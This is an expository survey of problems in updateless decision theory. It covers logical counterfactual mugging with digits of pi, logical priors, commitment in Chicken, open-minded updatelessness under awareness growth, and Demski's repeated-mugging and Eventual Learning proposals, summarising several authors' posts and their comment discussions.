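Most agents also start out ignorant of mathematics. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100 for an even digit. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit gives each case a probability of one half, and under that prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the digit, because otherwise Omega could choose a digit it knew was even and collect $100 from everyone who pays.

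To award the prize fairly, Omega must work out what an agent would do if an odd digit were even. The 10,001st digit, for example, is 5. If Omega simply runs the agent's program, the program will calculate that the digit is odd and never reach the case where it is even. Nesov's Omega edits the program, replacing the result of that calculation with "even", and sees whether the edited version pays.

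A commenter asked how Omega would find out what an agent would do if 1 were even, and thought any answer would be arbitrary because it would depend on how Omega made the edit. Nesov replied that this edit would be harder than one to a remote digit of pi, because the parity of 1 affects far more of the agent's reasoning, but he saw only a difference of degree.

Dai suggested that an agent facing such an Omega can't trust its own arithmetic. If it calculates that the digit is even, either the digit is even or Omega has edited the result, so the agent should act as though it did not know the answer, and pay. This argument resembles the suspicion of being a simulation, and it gives an agent that is certain its calculation is sound no reason to pay.

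### Caring about an impossible world

After an ordinary coin toss, an agent might pay because it cares about the world where the coin landed heads. An agent that has calculated the 10,000th digit and found that it is even has no such reason, because there is no coherent world where that digit is odd.

The case for paying anyway comes from consistency. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi and must write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and its winnings go to the AI. Choosing whether the successor should pay is equivalent to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers both outcomes equally likely, so it takes the bet and writes a successor that pays despite having proved that the digit is even.

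To agree with its author, the successor must keep a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements, no matter how obvious their truth or falsity becomes. It might then have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The post calls this conclusion startling but finds no clear way to avoid it.

One commenter saw no reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. Suppose a safe holds an ordinary object, and you can work out the combination by solving an arithmetic problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the solution. Another commenter thought the two kinds differed in a way that matters to UDT. An agent usually learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but it can learn from a calculation which worlds belong in the collection. An agent that learns the digit therefore has a reason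 to re-evaluate its whole policy, and the commenter tentatively concluded that it should not pay.

A logical prior also poses a technical difficulty, because it would have to follow different laws from ordinary probability. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of pi, so an agent that is certain of the axioms can't give a digit a probability of one half without breaking the ordinary laws.

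It is also unclear how much an agent should pretend not to know. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012), agents with different goals must agree on what a shared AI should pursue. They could fix the weights on their goals now, at the risk that later calculations make those weights look wrong, or they could let the AI set the weights once it knows more. Dai also asks whether they should bargain as though they knew even less than they do. If ignorance makes for better bargains, an agent that ignores what it knows about the digit might also have reason to ignore basic arithmetic.

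### Using information and keeping commitments

Learning can harm an agent even in more ordinary situations. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will avoid a crash, but anyone who knows this can make her swerve by driving straight. A driver who has resolved to ignore the other can't be pressured this way but may crash.

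Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that she would not solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If how she decides depends on what she has learned, a rival can still exploit that dependence. If it does not, she is already updateless and has made the decision without that knowledge. The same dilemma applies to any procedure she uses to choose between procedures.

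Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It can learn anything and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which will often mean using the information. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide which acts should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and two drivers who each expect the other to give way may both commit to driving on.

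Another commenter proposed that an agent should always update on calculations and never on observations. Such an agent pays after an ordinary coin toss but refuses once it has calculated the digit of pi, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in logical muggings, but expected them to be rare.

Soto objected that no sharp line separates truths of logic or meaning from truths about the world, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. He also thought that bargaining could reproduce the structure of a logical mugging, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of ignoring their calculations. The commenter answered that the line is clear enough for an agent with a defined channel for observations and a defined set of internal calculations. But this line can separate cases that seem alike. The agent would refuse to pay Omega if it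 had worked out the digit itself, but would pay if it had read the digit in a printed table.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Unlike all these agents, real agents often can't list the relevant possibilities at the start. They may later discover a possibility they had never conceived. This is called *awareness growth*, and it differs from getting evidence about possibilities they had already considered.

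When the commuter hears a forecast of rain, she gains ordinary evidence, and her plan already covers it. Suppose instead that it occurs to her one morning that the station may be replaying an old bulletin. Her prior contains no worlds in which this happens, and updating cannot add any.

She can still ask how she should have planned. If every bulletin were an old one unrelated to today's weather, the probability of rain would be 0.4 whatever the forecast. Taking the umbrella only after a forecast of rain would then be worth 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.4 × (−10) = −3.2, compared with −1.8 if the bulletins are current. Always taking it is worth −2 in both cases. If she should have given the replay a probability above one seventh, always taking the umbrella was the better policy, even though her utilities have not changed.

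Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), compare two ways to handle such discoveries. A *closed-minded* agent ignores them and keeps to its plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but the plan may be a bad one, or even impossible to follow if the discovery is a rule forbidding the next move. An *open-minded* agent works as follows:

1. It asks what prior it should have had at the start over everything it can now conceive, judged by its present standards.
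2. It finds the best policy by that revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done.
3. It follows that policy until its awareness grows again.

Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the revised prior. One suggestion, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between old probabilities constant. If two explanations had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one is assigned 0.2, the old ones become 0.48 and 0.32. But a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare. Someone who thinks a signed painting is more likely to be by a master than by his pupil should become less confident of this when it occurs to her that dealers sometimes add signatures.

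### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her whole plan. The predictor moves first and makes the best reply to that plan. Alice scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. The predictor will swerve if she plans to dare whatever happens, but will dare if she plans to swerve in response, so her best plan is to dare whatever happens.

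Now suppose the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it dares no matter what she plans. If p is the prior probability of this, always daring is worth −10p. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare. Swerving is better when p is above 0.1.

| Alice's plan if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.05 |
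|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is certain the predictor will swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes it might be crazy. She dares anyway if she is closed-minded, but if she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been. If she then treats the two types of predictor as equally likely because she lacks information, she sets p at 0.5 and swerves.

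The open-minded Alice has revised her prior, but she is still updateless. If she had settled on a 0.05 probability that the predictor is crazy, she would dare, because an expected payoff of −0.5 is better than the −1 from swerving. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so if the predictor has dared, it must be crazy, and she will crash by daring too. An agent that updated on this would swerve, but Alice keeps to her policy, as a UDT agent does in Bomb.

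If she settles on 0.5, a normal predictor can exploit her. It foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, and it can make her think of them by daring. She then gets −1 against a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. She could prevent this only by daring, which is the worse policy by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always be both *ex ante optimal* (following the best policy by its revised prior) and unexploitable in this sense.

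They describe an open-minded agent for each aim. The first always follows the best policy by its revised prior. The second does the same unless that would leave it open to exploitation, in which case it keeps its old policy. They prefer the first because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Alice's policy loses 1 to a normal predictor but avoids a loss of 10 to a crazy one, and by her revised prior that trade was worthwhile.

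They allow that an open-minded agent might have reason to become closed-minded. Other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. The agent might also expect later reflection to give it beliefs that it now rejects.

### Paying Omega every week

Demski defends open-mindedness on the broader ground that an agent must be able to learn. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a mugging that repeats forever. After the agent first pays, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would pay. If each extra dollar is always worth the same to it, a UDT agent that pays once pays every time. After 100 weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of the case where the coin landed heads, which it has long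 known didn't happen.

Demski expected readers to feel increasingly foolish as they imagined paying, but several did not. In the discussion of his post, one commenter compared the case to a single mugging paid in instalments. Another was willing to pay forever if the outcome depended on a coin toss, but not if it depended on a digit of pi. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

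He thought another example more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability one half to being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Paying is worth ½ × $4,950, and refusing is worth half the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if that reward exceeds $4,950. Even if Lizard World has a probability of only one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million is enough to make the agent refuse. It would still refuse for the sake of that reward after living on Earth for decades.

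This has the same structure as the No-mega case, but Demski draws a wider lesson from it. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. A broad prior includes many strange worlds, and under UDT any of them can keep influencing the agent's behaviour. A commenter suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

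He considers a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Let Pₙ be the agent's prior updated on everything it has observed up to time n. At time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) were always 0, this would be ordinary UDT, and if f(t) were t, it would be ordinary updating. An agent could update on each fact a year after learning it. If Omega asked for money every week because of a single coin toss, this agent would pay for 52 weeks and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss.

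The delay makes the agent inconsistent. By its original prior, each payment after the first year is worth as much as the earlier ones, apart from any discount for time, so it would have wanted to commit to continuing. Demski does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He replies that an agent should defer to its original prior only if that prior deserves trust. Decision problems usually assume that it does by stating the correct probabilities.

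Demski imagines an AI that knows people's values but is unsure which of two priors matches their own. If it could find out, people would want it to switch to that prior rather than keep using an even mixture of the two. He thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

A commenter objected that ordinary UDT can handle such uncertainty. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, the other brings a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. A UDT agent whose prior ties the location of the money to the result of the calculation will do the calculation and open the right envelope. Without time to calculate, it will open neither, because a random choice has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10,000 = −$4,950. Demski answered that this works only if what happens under each hypothesis has no effect on the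 world described by the other, a condition that also fails in the cases that led him to Geometric UDT.

He also suggests that bargaining between the branches could limit how often the agent pays. Suppose it has $500, Omega will come five times, and it maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
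| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This assumes that both branches would have nothing without an agreement. If each would instead keep its $500, any payment would leave the tails branch worse off than no agreement, so the agent would never pay.

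### New ideas and new evidence

Open-minded agents revise their priors for some discoveries and not for others, so they need a way to tell which discoveries should count. One critic of Demski's post doubted that any general method could identify in advance which revisions are safe. Another agent might punish you for revising your view of which prior you endorse, just as it might punish you for updating on a coin. Demski was content to rule out such punishment in idealised cases, and hoped to "have some cake and eat some too" by paying Omega some of the time. The critic replied that each payment still requires a choice between having the cake and eating it.

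Alice's case shows that a single event can produce both kinds of discovery. When the predictor dares, Alice gets the idea of a crazy predictor and evidence that she is facing one. She is supposed to use the idea and disregard the evidence. But she must also decide how probable she should have thought crazy predictors were, and she has just seen one driver behave like that. If seeing this raises her answer from 0.05 to 0.2, she swerves instead of daring. She has then done what an updating agent would do, though she may believe she has only corrected her prior.

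The boundary is also unclear when nothing new happens in the world. One of the proposal's originators said in the discussion that they also meant agents to revise their priors through "philosophy", by reflecting on the principles for setting them. Someone might decide on reflection that a prior should give no weight to impossible worlds, and so refuse to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of pi, but another person might call this updating on arithmetic.

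An open-minded agent can therefore keep its utilities and still reverse its ranking of policies. Alice scores a crash at −10 throughout, but she ranks daring first before the idea occurs to her and swerving first afterwards. She can say that swerving was always the better policy by the prior she should have had, and she has only now discovered this, but the ranking she held has still changed. Only a closed-minded agent is sure to keep the same ranking, and it does so by disregarding what it has discovered.

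Utilities may need revision too. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. Alice can assign a utility to an encounter with a crazy predictor because she already knows how bad a crash is. But a woman who had never imagined that a machine could copy her would have no settled view about how much her copy's money matters, and her existing utilities might not determine one.
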